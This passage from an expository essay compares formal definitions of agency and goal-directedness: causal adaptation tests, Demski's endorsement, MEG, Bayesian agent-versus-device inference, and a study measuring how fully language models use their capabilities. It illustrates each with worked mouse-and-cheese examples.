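The two mice that adapt are agents under this definition, and the two with fixed reflexes are not. The graph shows that the contrary mouse acts because of the cheese, but we have to look at how its policy changes to see that it wants to avoid the cheese.

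Before the swap, the cheese, the movement and the outcome occur together equally often in the records of the two ordinary mice, so any measure calculated from those frequencies gives both mice the same score. The mutual information, for example, is 0.28 bits for both. Only changing where the passages lead distinguishes them. A longer record would not, and neither would moving the cheese, as in the test of Flint's definition, because both mice would follow it.

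A record that happened to include a swap of the passages could show a difference in the mouse's behavior, but this might be misleading. If the passages were swapped only at night, a mouse that moved differently in the dark might seem to have adapted. An experimenter who decides when to swap them can rule this out.

The swap is not enough to test every mouse. If a mouse can't see the cheese, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, both movements are equally good before and after the swap, so even a perfectly rational mouse would have no reason to change. The experimenter could instead put the cheese on the right 90% of the time. If the left-going mouse then learns to go right, it is an agent, although its movements still carry no information about where the cheese is in any one trial. If it keeps going left, it might still be an agent with a goal that the experimenter hasn't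 thought to test.

### Who decides what counts as a mechanism

In the discussion of the summary, the researcher Ryan Carey objected that the method can't be used until someone decides what counts as a policy and which of its causes represent the effects of an action. He asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant fights because it represents a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition showed more about how hard it is to identify agents than about how to identify them.

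Everitt agreed that the method relies on dividing the variables, but replied that repeated trials provide a natural way to do so. Kenton and colleagues treat a change in a single trial as a change to an ordinary variable. If the change lasts across trials, so that the mouse can learn about it, they treat it as a change of mechanism.

This works well in a laboratory but less well for a system that adapts within a trial. Suppose a mouse can see whether the passages cross and always takes the one that leads to the cheese. If the crossing is modeled as a mechanism, the mouse changes its policy in response and counts as an agent. If it is modeled as another observation, the policy stays the same and the mouse may not count as an agent. Language models raise the same problem, because a model with fixed parameters can read about a change in its situation and revise its plan.

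The procedure's labels also depend on which variables we include. It labels the icy mouse's position as the utility if we leave out whether the mouse gets the cheese, and as a decision if we leave out the mouse's choice. Some AI systems train a "critic" to predict the reward for each action and an "actor" to choose the action that the critic rates highest. Similarly, a detailed model of such a system contains two agents, while a coarser one contains a single agent that seeks reward. In the discussion, zac_kenton expected that some agency would still be present when the level of detail changed, but had no result to prove it.

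In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott and colleagues accept that agency is relative to the variables in the model. Someone with a broken sprinkler has no agency in a model of only the sprinkler and the grass, but may have agency in a model that includes walking around the garden. This makes the definition less objective than it first appears, but not arbitrary, because once someone has chosen the variables and said how to change them, experiments can determine whether agency is present.

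### Degrees of adaptation

An arrow between two mechanisms is either present or absent, so a mouse that changes its behaviour slightly after the swap is classified the same way as one that adapts completely. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards and how many kinds of change it can handle. For example, the swap lowers the ordinary mouse's chance of eating from 0.8 to 0.2. A mouse that returns to 0.8 has recovered the whole loss, and one that reaches only 0.5 has recovered half.

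How quickly a system adapts also matters. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur. MacDermott and colleagues cite Daniel Dennett's ranking of agents by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. These suggestions answer the objection that the definition doesn't allow for degrees of agency, but they provide several scores and no rule for combining them. MEG provides a single score, but it measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, not how behaviour changes when its effects change.

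### Systems that inherit their goals

The mouse with the fixed reflex fails the test, but if its ancestors had lived with crossed passages, natural selection would probably have given it the opposite reflex. Likewise, engineers who knew that the heater would cool the room would have designed a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat is an agent only when taken together with the process that created it. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, they consider the training process an agent but generally not the finished policy, because it can no longer adapt. They emphasize that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

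Everitt gives the same answer about the spinal reflex, which he says reflects a decision by evolution. He distinguishes systems that only inherit agency from "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

This reply is convincing only if we attribute agency to the whole process and not to its product. A plumber who picks a rock to block a pipe would have picked a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the plumber and the rock together pass the test. If we said the rock inherited the plumber's agency, we would be counting as an agent the kind of object the definition was meant to exclude. The mouse with the fixed reflex differs from the rock because it responds to where the cheese is. But mutual information already measures that difference, and responding to the cheese's location isn't adapting to the effects of an action.

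### Is gradient descent an agent?

If a training process can be an agent, then perhaps gradient descent, which Flint's program uses to find √2, can be one too. The decision is the program's final estimate x, and the utility rises as (x² − 2)² falls. If someone changes the 2 to a 3, and the program calculates its slopes from the new function, it settles at about 1.732 instead of 1.414. If the function is a constant, which x can't affect, the slope is always zero and the estimate stays at its starting value of 1, whatever the constant is. The program therefore passes the test for a decision that serves a utility.

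Altair would not call gradient descent an agent, because it moves up an ordering without weighing gambles. Garrabrant's description also seems to exclude it, since it doesn't model where its steps will eventually lead. One could reply that the slope is itself a prediction of what the next small step will do. The disagreement is about how much foresight an agent needs. The causal test can't settle this, because it shows only whether the final choice changes.

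The same reasoning might also make a ball in a valley an agent. If someone reshapes the valley, the ball comes to rest in a different place, and if the ground is level, the ball stays where it is, whatever its height. We could therefore describe its resting place as a decision that serves the goal of being low. The slope of the function determines each step of the program as directly as the slope of the ground pushes the ball. If we excluded the ball because the ground is an ordinary cause of its movement and not something it adapts to, we would have to exclude the program too. To count only the program as an agent, we would need a way to distinguish a system that learns what its actions do from one that is pushed towards a particular result.

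## Agency as choices an observer would copy

The causal definition identifies agents by testing how they adapt. Abram Demski, who distinguished selection from control, asks instead when one system has reason to regard another as an agent. In *Meaning and Agency* (2023), he tries to formalize the intentional stance, Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. Roughly, an observer sees a system as an agent if she would copy its choices to pursue its goal. Demski calls this relation endorsement, a term he credits to Garrabrant, and also bases a theory of meaning on it.

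### Adopting someone else's belief

The simplest kind of endorsement concerns beliefs. Let P₁ be the observer's probabilities and P₂ those of another system. The observer endorses the other's belief about X if, for every value p that it might take,

P₁(X | "P₂(X) = p") = p

In other words, if she supposes that the other system gives X a probability of p, she gives X the same probability. In Demski's example, Alice and Bob both think a coin is equally likely to land heads or tails. Bob looks at it after the flip and becomes nearly certain which it is. Alice hasn't looked, but she knows that Bob's beliefs are now correlated with the coin and that hers are not. If she supposes that Bob is 99% sure of heads, she is 99% sure too. She only has to think he is better informed than she is, not that he is infallible. If she thought he hadn't looked, she would stay at 50% however confident he was.

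Correlation is necessary for Alice to endorse Bob's belief, but not sufficient. Suppose Bob gets only a glimpse of the coin and is right nine times out of ten. If he reports 90% confidence in what he saw, Alice endorses his belief. If he reports 99%, she doesn't, because her own probability given his report is 90%. The mutual information between his belief and the coin is 0.53 bits in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

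Endorsement is also one-way. Bob, who has seen the coin, doesn't endorse Alice's 50% estimate. Demski considers this asymmetry essential, because people who could endorse only opinions they already held could never improve their views.

### From beliefs to choices

The same definition works for expected values. The observer endorses another system's estimate of a quantity if, supposing that estimate is x, her own is also x. But this doesn't extend to choices. Suppose a prize is behind door 1, 2 or 3, and Bob's expected value for the number of the right door is 2. He might be certain of door 2, or he might have no idea. He might even know that the prize is behind door 1 or door 3, so he should avoid door 2.

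Demski therefore adds a choice function C, which picks one option from a set A on the basis of some beliefs and a utility function. The simplest choice function picks the option with the highest expected utility. An earlier version of the essay assumed that everyone chooses this way, but that gives the observer unlimited computing power, which makes it hard for her to recognize agents with less. Agent 1 endorses agent 2 as optimizing the utility function U₂ if, for every option a that agent 2 might choose,

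C₁(A | "C₂(A) = a") = a

U₂ is the goal of both choices, but each agent relies on its own beliefs. So Alice asks what she would do if she had Bob's goal, kept her own beliefs and knew what he had chosen.

If U₂ depends only on the option chosen, Demski calls this selection endorsement. For example, Bob might look for the shortest route through forty towns on a map. Alice has the same map but can't do the calculation, so she takes his route. If U₂ also depends on the state of the world, Demski calls it control endorsement. For example, whether to carry an umbrella depends on the weather, and Alice might copy Bob's choice because he has seen the forecast. Control endorsement is Demski's formal version of the intentional stance.

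The same system can fit both descriptions. We could say that a smart thermostat controls a house's temperature, which it has to estimate, or that it selects the setting that scores best according to its own readings. The second description moves the thermostat's beliefs into its goal, so Demski expects that description to be more complicated if the thermostat works well.

Belief endorsement is a special case of control endorsement in which the choice is which probability to report. The utility comes from a proper scoring rule, under which an honest report has the best expected score. One such rule penalizes a forecaster by the squared difference between her probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

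Alice doesn't have to share Bob's goal. A chess player can see that her opponent is playing to win and still hope he loses. If U₂ is Alice's own utility function, Demski calls the endorsement "absolute", and Alice is content for Bob to act on her behalf.

### The observer's own beliefs as the baseline

Yudkowsky's passenger measures his friend's optimization against a baseline in which the car turns at random. Demski points out that the passenger actually expects to reach the airport whichever turns the car takes. To get the baseline, he has to forget his friend while remembering everything else about the city. Demski suspects that any general method for doing this would already need a way to detect agents.

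To decide whether he endorses his friend's choice, the passenger asks which way he would turn if he wanted to get to the airport and knew that his friend would turn left. He would turn left too, because his friend knows the streets and he doesn't. The baseline is what the passenger believes, so he doesn't have to forget anything.

This is an advantage, although the passenger still has to decide which part of the world counts as his friend's choice and what the alternatives were. Endorsement also suits goals that a system can achieve only once. In the discussion of the essay, Demski says that Flint's definition works better for "be president" than for "become President in 2030", because the definition requires stable behaviour over time.

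### Which mice an observer would copy

An observer hasn't seen the cheese and thinks it equally likely to be on either side. If the ordinary mouse goes left, the cheese is probably there, so she would go left too if she wanted cheese. She would copy the contrary mouse if she wanted to avoid cheese, so she sees it as an agent whose goal is to avoid cheese.

| Mouse | Chance that the cheese is where the mouse went | Would she copy it to get cheese? | Would she copy it to avoid cheese? |
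|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8 | Yes | No |
| Random | 0.5 | No reason to | No reason to |
| Left-going | 0.5 | No reason to | No reason to |
| Contrary | 0 | No | Yes |

For the random and left-going mice, both options are equally good whatever the mouse does, so whether these mice count as agents under the formula depends on how the observer breaks ties. It seems best to count a system as an agent only if copying it is better than the alternatives.

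An observer who has seen the cheese doesn't endorse the ordinary mouse, because she wouldn't follow it the one time in five it goes the wrong way. Other observers have only partial information. Suppose an observer is 70% sure that the cheese is on the left, and the mouse goes right. If its errors are independent of hers, the probability that the cheese is on the right is 0.24/0.38, or 0.63, so she follows the mouse. If she had been 90% sure, the probability would be only 0.31. In general, she copies the mouse as long as her confidence in either side is below 80%, the mouse's accuracy.

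Endorsement depends on what an observer can learn from the mouse's choice, regardless of why the mouse made it. She would also copy a blindfolded mouse if she knew that an experimenter was pushing it towards the cheese. She would treat the mouse that can learn and the one with a fixed reflex alike until someone crossed the passages. If she learned of the change, she would stop copying both, then resume copying the mouse that can learn once it had adapted.

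A more serious difficulty is that the definition doesn't restrict the goal. Suppose U₂ is 1 for doing whatever the random mouse does and 0 for anything else. An observer with that goal would copy the random mouse every time, and similar goals would make a coin or a falling rock count as an agent. This again defines the target as whatever happened. Without some penalty for complex goals, control endorsement can't rule anything out. Demski suggests that an interpretation is better if it uses a simpler utility function, much as Yudkowsky counts the length of a goal's description, but Demski leaves this among his open questions.

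### Ranking agents by conditional endorsement

Endorsement is yes-or-no, while Yudkowsky's score comes in degrees. To allow for degrees, Demski asks whether the observer would still copy one agent after learning what another had chosen. Suppose Alice endorses both Bob and Carol. She trusts Carol more if she would still copy Carol after learning Bob's choice, but wouldn't still copy Bob after learning Carol's.

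This works well for mice whose errors are independent. Suppose one mouse is right 80% of the time and another 90%. If they go in different directions, the better mouse is right with probability 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, so the observer follows it. If both were right 80% of the time, she would have no reason to follow one over the other when they disagreed, and they would rank equally.

A ranking should be transitive, meaning that if Carol ranks above Bob and Bob above Dave, then Carol ranks above Dave. Demski expected conditional endorsement to be transitive but hadn't checked. A commenter showed that it isn't, with an example in which the observer has to match a hidden fair coin by playing 0 or 1. She has three advisers:

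- a careless adviser, who sees the coin but plays the wrong number a quarter of the time;
- a careful adviser, who sees the coin and is wrong once in a hundred times;
- an informer, who plays 1 if the careful adviser is wrong and 0 otherwise.

If the observer knows what the informer and the careless adviser played, she copies the careless adviser, because she can learn nothing about the coin from the informer's number. The careless adviser therefore ranks above the informer. If she knows what the careless and careful advisers played, she copies the careful one, because even when they disagree, the careful adviser is right with probability 0.2475/0.255, or 97%. So the careful adviser ranks above the careless one.

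By transitivity, the careful adviser should also rank above the informer. But if the informer plays 1, the observer knows that the careful adviser is wrong, so she plays the opposite number. Although this happens only one time in a hundred, endorsement requires her to copy the careful adviser every time.

The commenter gave a similar example for beliefs. Two advisers each see the coin and are independently wrong a quarter of the time. A third reports the probability of heads given both opinions, and an informer reveals whether one of the first two was wrong. The commenter gave the third adviser's probability as 15/16 when the first two both say heads, but it should be 9/10, since they are both right nine times as often as they are both wrong. The example still works, because an observer who hears that one of two agreeing advisers is wrong knows that both are wrong.

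The commenter tentatively suggested assuming that advisers carry no information about one another, though full independence seemed too strong. With a fair coin and independent errors that are equally common for heads and tails, the ranking is transitive, because the observer always prefers the more accurate of two good advisers. But advisers often learn from the same sources or from each other, so their errors are rarely independent.

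### Agents who know less than the observer

The definition seems to recognize only agents that are at least as good as the observer at what they are trying to do. One commenter on *Meaning and Agency* objected that children are clearly agents, yet an adult can usually do better than a child at whatever the child is trying to do. Another gave the example of chess. If Alice plays better than Bob, she won't copy his moves, even if Carol, who plays worse than Bob, would.

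Demski replies that children may qualify because they often surprise him in pursuing their own goals. More generally, he proposes judging a system from viewpoints with less time, memory or data. An observer who has seen the cheese can judge the ordinary mouse from her viewpoint before she looked, when she would have copied it. A grandmaster with one second to think might copy an amateur who had an hour. Demski suggests that an observer should usually judge from her prior, her beliefs before she made any observations.

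A third commenter noted that how the options are described also matters. An adult can pick up a cup more reliably than a toddler, but if she had to specify the force in every muscle or the timing of each nerve impulse, she would do better to copy the toddler's choices.

These replies answer the objection, but they also make it easier for simple devices to qualify as agents. An observer who wanted to point into the wind but didn't know its direction would copy a weathervane. One could accept this and treat agency as a matter of degree, measured by how much an observer can know and still copy the system. For the ordinary mouse, the limit is 80% certainty about where the cheese is. With more complicated choices, though, an observer's knowledge can't be measured on a single scale.

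### Endorsing one's future self

Belief endorsement resembles the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen introduced in 1984. As Spohn (2023) states it, if you suppose that your probabilities tomorrow will have certain values, your present probabilities under that supposition should have the same values. In Demski's terms, you should endorse the beliefs of your future self. It follows that your present probability should equal the average of the probabilities you might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely you are to have each one. For example, before Alice looks at the coin, she expects her probability of heads to become either 100% or 0%, with equal chance, and the average is her present 50%.

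The principle has obvious exceptions. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew the sirens' song would distort his judgement, and people who plan to get drunk shouldn't endorse what they will believe while drunk. Briggs writes in *Distorted Reflection* that the principle is intuitively plausible but faces many apparent counterexamples, and Spohn considers it well known that the principle holds only under restrictions. These cases matter less to Demski because he studies when endorsement holds and doesn't require it between a person's present and future selves.

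Philosophers have defended the principle with bets. Suppose someone thinks rain has a probability of 50% but is sure to think tomorrow that it is below 20%. Today he would pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and tomorrow he would sell it back for less than 20 cents, so he is certain to lose money. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, Van Fraassen (1995) drops these arguments because they assume a model of decisions that may be too simple. He instead imagines a weather forecaster who announces at 6 p.m. that the chance of rain is 50%, although his own rules for updating overnight are certain to take it below 20%. The forecaster's method is flawed whether or not anyone bets against him. Van Fraassen concludes that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions they might later hold. This version also applies to people whose opinions are too vague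 for exact probabilities.

### Letting someone decide without copying them

Exact agreement is also too strict a requirement for experts who doubt themselves. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) describe a case with two possibilities, a and b, that you consider equally likely. The expert gives a probability of 0.9 to a if a is true, and 0.8 to b if b is true. If you learn that she gives 0.9 to a, you can be certain of a, so you don't adopt her number. She isn't certain herself, because she doesn't know whether her opinions are those of an expert. But her probabilities are closer to the truth than yours whichever possibility is true, and you would be glad to let her decide for you.

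Dorst and colleagues therefore define deference as preferring, for any decision, to use the expert's probabilities instead of your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. For every quantity X and every threshold t,

E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

where E is your own expected value. A commenter on *Meaning and Agency* proposed using Total Trust in place of endorsement.

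The difference also arises with an expert who has no such doubts but is slightly overconfident. *Local Trust* gives the example of a weather forecaster who uses only four probabilities.

| Forecast of rain | How often she gives it | Your probability of rain when you hear it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

You don't endorse her beliefs, because when she says 75% you believe 70%. But you control-endorse her as a bettor, because you would rather let her decide any bet on rain than decide yourself without a forecast, when your probability of rain is 40%. Suppose a ticket costs 72 cents and pays $1 if it rains. She buys it if her probability is 75% or 100%. Averaged over those two cases, your probability of rain is 75%, so you would buy it too. If she declines, your probability is 17%, and you would also decline.

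But if she has to report a probability, control endorsement fails, because you would change her 75% to 70%. You would still prefer her reports to a constant 40%, since their average squared error is 0.15 instead of 0.24. Control endorsement therefore classifies the same forecaster differently depending on how much her choice reveals about her beliefs, while she satisfies Total Trust on the question of rain in every case. Total Trust seems the better test of agency, because an overconfident forecaster is still trying to predict the weather. Total Trust doesn't help with children, because an observer who knows better has no reason to let a child decide.

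### What the account leaves unproved

Demski describes his account as a sketch. He wants it to lead to a representation theorem, which would show that any system meeting certain conditions must behave as if it had beliefs and goals of a particular form. No such theorem exists yet for endorsement. The account takes its notion of belief from other theories, and Demski leaves open whether one can prove within it that capable agents have beliefs.

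The quotation marks in the formulas also hide a difficulty, which is that Alice needs a translation before she can read Bob's belief as a probability. At first, his belief is only a fact about the world to her, like the position of a needle on a gauge. If Bob had confused the words "heads" and "tails", she could still rely on him by swapping them. One commenter thought this translation was the hard part of the problem. Demski agreed that something has to turn Bob's belief into an event that Alice can reason about, but he didn't specify what.

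Finally, the definition presupposes an observer who already has beliefs and makes choices. It can explain how Alice recognizes Bob as an agent, but it needs another observer to explain what makes Alice an agent.

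## Agency as behaviour that a goal predicts

Demski's observer recognizes an agent by asking what she would choose in its place. In Dennett's original intentional stance, the observer only has to predict what the system will do by assuming that it acts rationally. If the predictions are good, Dennett thinks she is justified in ascribing beliefs and goals to the system, whatever it is made of.

The main alternative is the physical stance, which predicts a system from its construction and the laws of physics. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples: a falling stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer. Newton's laws explain why the stone's path is a parabola, whereas a desire to reach the ground does not. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "switch on the heating when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are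 about equally simple. For game-playing computers, the goal is the much shorter description. One of AlphaGo's neural networks can play Go well without searching ahead, and a mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while "it wants to win" is four words. Levine finds the intentional stance increasingly useful for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, for example, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

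### From a stance to a number

MEG measures how much a goal improves predictions of behaviour. To calculate it, MacDermott and colleagues choose a decision and a utility function that the decision might serve, then follow three steps.

1. For each level of expected utility that some policy can reach, find the most random policy that reaches it, meaning the one with the highest entropy given what the system observes. This policy assumes nothing about the system except its goal and its level of success.
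2. Score each of these candidate policies by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the system's actual actions, and keep the best score.
3. Subtract the score of a forecaster who considers all actions equally likely.

For one decision with n options, this gives

MEG = max E[ln π(D|S)] − ln(1/n)

where S is what the system observes, D is its action, the average is over its actual behaviour, and π ranges over the candidate policies. The candidates cover every level of success because a system can pursue a goal badly.

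For a single decision, each candidate policy chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the action's expected utility. β measures how consistently the policy favours better actions. When β is zero, the policy chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows, the probability that it chooses the best action approaches one.

Let eating be worth +1 to the mouse and not eating −1. Every candidate goes towards the cheese with some probability p, whichever side the cheese is on. The candidate that best predicts the ordinary mouse has p = 0.8, which corresponds to β = ln 2. Its score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing at random scores ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. For a mouse that always goes towards the cheese, the best candidate predicts every move with certainty and scores 0, so the MEG is 0.69 nats.

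MEG adapts an older technique for inferring goals from behaviour. The older technique fixes β at 1, so it would give the perfect mouse a score of −0.13, and doubling the utilities would raise the score to −0.018 even though the mouse's behaviour is the same. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the MEG score, because the best β halves.

### When the cheese never moves

The ordinary mouse's MEG of 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits, equals the mutual information between the cheese's position and the mouse's movement. Both calculations subtract 0.50 nats, the entropy of the movement once the cheese's position is known, from 0.69 nats. The 0.69 is the entropy of the mouse's own movements in mutual information, and the entropy of a random choice between two options in MEG. These two entropies are equal here only because the mouse goes left and right equally often.

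If the cheese is always on the left and the mouse always goes left, the mutual information between the cheese's position and the mouse's movement is zero, because neither varies. But the goal of eating the cheese predicts every move, while a random guess would be right half the time, so the mouse's MEG is 0.69 nats, the maximum.

For any single decision, the definitions give

MEG = I(S;D) + [ln n − H(D)] − misfit

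The bracket measures how unevenly the system uses its options. The misfit is the average divergence of its actual policy from the best candidate. It is zero when the system behaves exactly as the goal predicts. The table gives each term in nats, with the cheese equally likely to be on either side unless stated otherwise.

| Mouse | Mutual information | Unevenness | Misfit | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
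| Ordinary | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left-going | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Contrary | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Left-going, cheese always on the left | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary, behind glass | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |

The last two rows are a problem for any definition of agency as correlation between the world and action. A system can be as goal-directed as possible without this correlation, and it can have the correlation without being directed at the goal in question. MEG depends on whether the action serves the goal. An observer needs a goal and a causal model of what each action leads to in order to judge this, and the joint distribution of world and action contains neither.

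MEG doesn't measure whether the left-going mouse would follow the cheese if the cheese moved. If the cheese is on the left only 80% of the time, the left-going mouse and the ordinary mouse both score 0.19 nats because they eat equally often, although only the ordinary mouse looks to see where the cheese is. In a single decision with a known utility function, equal expected utility always means equal MEG. The logarithm of a candidate's probability for an action is β times the action's expected utility, minus a term that is the same for every action, so the average of this logarithm depends on the system only through the expected utility it achieves.

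### What the score guarantees

MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of MEG. The first is that replacing the utility function u with au + b leaves MEG unchanged for any nonzero a. The policies that reach a given expected utility under u also reach the corresponding level under au + b, and vice versa, so both functions give the same candidate policies.

Second, MEG is never negative and never exceeds ln n, or the sum of ln n over all the decisions if there are several. It can't fall below zero because the random policy is always one of the candidates. It reaches the upper limit when there is only one optimal policy and the system follows it. Larger problems allow higher scores because they leave more room for a system's behaviour to differ from random.

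Third, a system has zero MEG towards anything it can't affect, because every policy then has the same expected utility and the only candidate is the random one. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that without cheese, a mouse that wanders at random is indistinguishable from one that is looking for cheese. This is true, and both score zero. They conclude that the two are equally goal-directed, but a zero can also mean that the setting provides no evidence either way, in which case the experimenter has to add cheese to tell the mice apart.

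The first property also holds for negative values of a, so the contrary mouse scores as high as one that never misses. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could be made negative whenever the system does worse than chance. Without this change, the ordinary mouse with a fixed reflex still has an MEG of 0.19 nats after an experimenter crosses the passages and it reaches the cheese only 20% of the time. The goal that best predicts its behaviour is now avoiding cheese, though the mouse itself hasn't changed. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that calculating MEG under such interventions might separate true goals from ones that fit only in a particular setting, but they leave this to future work.

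### When nobody knows the goal

An observer may suspect that a system has a goal without knowing what it is. For example, a recommender system might be influencing its users' preferences in some unknown direction. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues calculate MEG for every utility function in a chosen class and take the highest value. The class can consist of all functions of chosen target variables. If the target is whether the mouse eats, there are only three functions to consider, for a mouse that likes cheese, dislikes it or doesn't care. The first two always give the same MEG.

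The target variables must not include the system's own actions. Otherwise any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what the policy does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think we would learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

An observer can find a system's goal without looking far into the future. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions are independent of some later result given certain intermediate variables, then the system's MEG towards those variables is at least as high as its MEG towards the later result. A system directed at next week's state of the world must therefore also appear directed at tomorrow's.

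This makes it easier to detect that a system has a goal but harder to tell which goal it has. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just not to be hungry, and whether it would want cheese that it could eat only later. If two goals predict the same behaviour in every setting the experimenter tries, they get the same score. Testing new settings can distinguish some of these goals, but a goal can always be refined further.

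The paper's experiments use CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping off a cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. The agent receives +10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. For the unknown-goal score, a small neural network represents the possible utility functions.

In the first experiment, the agent followed the best policy except on a fraction ε of its moves. As ε rose from 0.1 to 0.9, MEG for the actual reward fell from 2.4 to 0.008 nats, and MEG for an unknown goal fell from 26.1 to 0.09. In the second experiment, the agent always followed the best policy, and the researchers made the task easier by extending the goal to more squares.

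| Goal squares | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for an unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward mostly falls as the task gets easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of a goal. The unknown-goal score stays high because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicts its path better than the actual reward does.

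With one goal square, the unknown-goal score is lower than the known-goal score, although it should be at least as high because it is a maximum over many utility functions. The search for the best function can get stuck, so the algorithm gives only a lower bound. The known-goal score is also very sensitive to mistakes. It falls from 37.8 for perfect play to 2.4 when a tenth of the moves are wrong, probably because a few slips beside a cliff lose a lot of reward.

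The calculation may be infeasible for larger problems because it requires trying many policies in the environment. Having several agents makes the calculation harder still. In an example from Rajcic and Søgaard, two mice compete for the same cheese, and each mouse's best move depends on the other's. The known methods for solving such games take time that grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

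### Goals against mechanisms

MEG measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than pure chance does, whereas Dennett compares the goal with a mechanical explanation. A thermostat that always chooses correctly between "on" and "off" has the maximum MEG, although a mechanical rule predicts its behaviour just as well. Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule to make Dennett's comparison directly.

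They consider two kinds of description. A "device" maps what it has just perceived and done to its next action. An "agent" has a goal and takes the best action towards it, apart from occasional errors. If both kinds are equally likely at first, the probability that a system is an agent after some observed behaviour is

P(agent) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where M_agent is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to that behaviour, and M_device is the average for the device descriptions.

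In the test, a triangle moves around a walled grid containing four coloured balloons. Each possible agent has the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The possible devices respond to the square in front of them and the direction of their last move.

| Behaviour | Verdict | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | 300 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
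| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The indirect route is stronger evidence of agency than the direct one, because a simple reactive rule has more chances to fail on a longer path. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The test classed it as a device until Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals occasionally, after which the test clearly favoured "agent". The result therefore depends on which agents and devices the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition relative.

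Kenton and colleagues object that the test can't work when few behaviours are possible. If a system makes one choice between two options, its behaviour takes no longer to describe than any goal. This objection is partly right, as we can see from the mouse example. Suppose a device has a separate, unknown tendency for each position of the cheese, while an agent either seeks or avoids cheese with an unknown error rate. By the paper's formulas, the odds after one trial are even whatever the mouse does. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the odds in favour of "agent" reach only 26 to 1 after 100 trials, half with the cheese on each side. The test works slowly here because an observer who assumes a goal has only one fewer number to learn.

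Their other objection is that the test depends only on what a system does, so a rock that happens to fit a pipe could count as an agent. MEG has the same weakness. If an observer treats the rock's size as a decision, and only that size blocks the pipe, the rock gets the maximum score.

### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

In the MEG calculations above, success determined the score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, argue that success says more about a system's capabilities than about its goals. Tom Everitt is also a co-author of the MEG paper. The new definition asks how much of its capability a system uses:

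GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the system's average reward, R₀ is the average reward for acting at random, and R_c is what the system would get if it fully used its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative score means worse than chance.

Suppose one mouse has poor eyesight, sees the cheese on the correct side 80% of the time and always goes where it sees it. Another has perfect eyesight but goes to the correct side only 80% of the time. An experimenter who records only the cheese's location and the mice's movements would calculate a MEG of 0.19 nats for both. Under the new definition, the first mouse scores 1 and the second scores 0.6. MEG could distinguish them only if the experimenter also recorded what the first mouse saw. A limit on how well a system can calculate is much harder to record than a limit on its eyesight.

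R_c is hard to find. Everitt and colleagues break a task into parts, test a model on each part alone, and simulate how well it would do on the whole task if it did each part equally well there. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. Each measurement of a block has a random error of about 10%, but the model can measure as often as it likes. The researchers separately test how accurately the model estimates a block's height when that is its only task.

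All eight models tested, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not take them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the others when it also had to plan one, so its score was lower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, though not to the level it was capable of.

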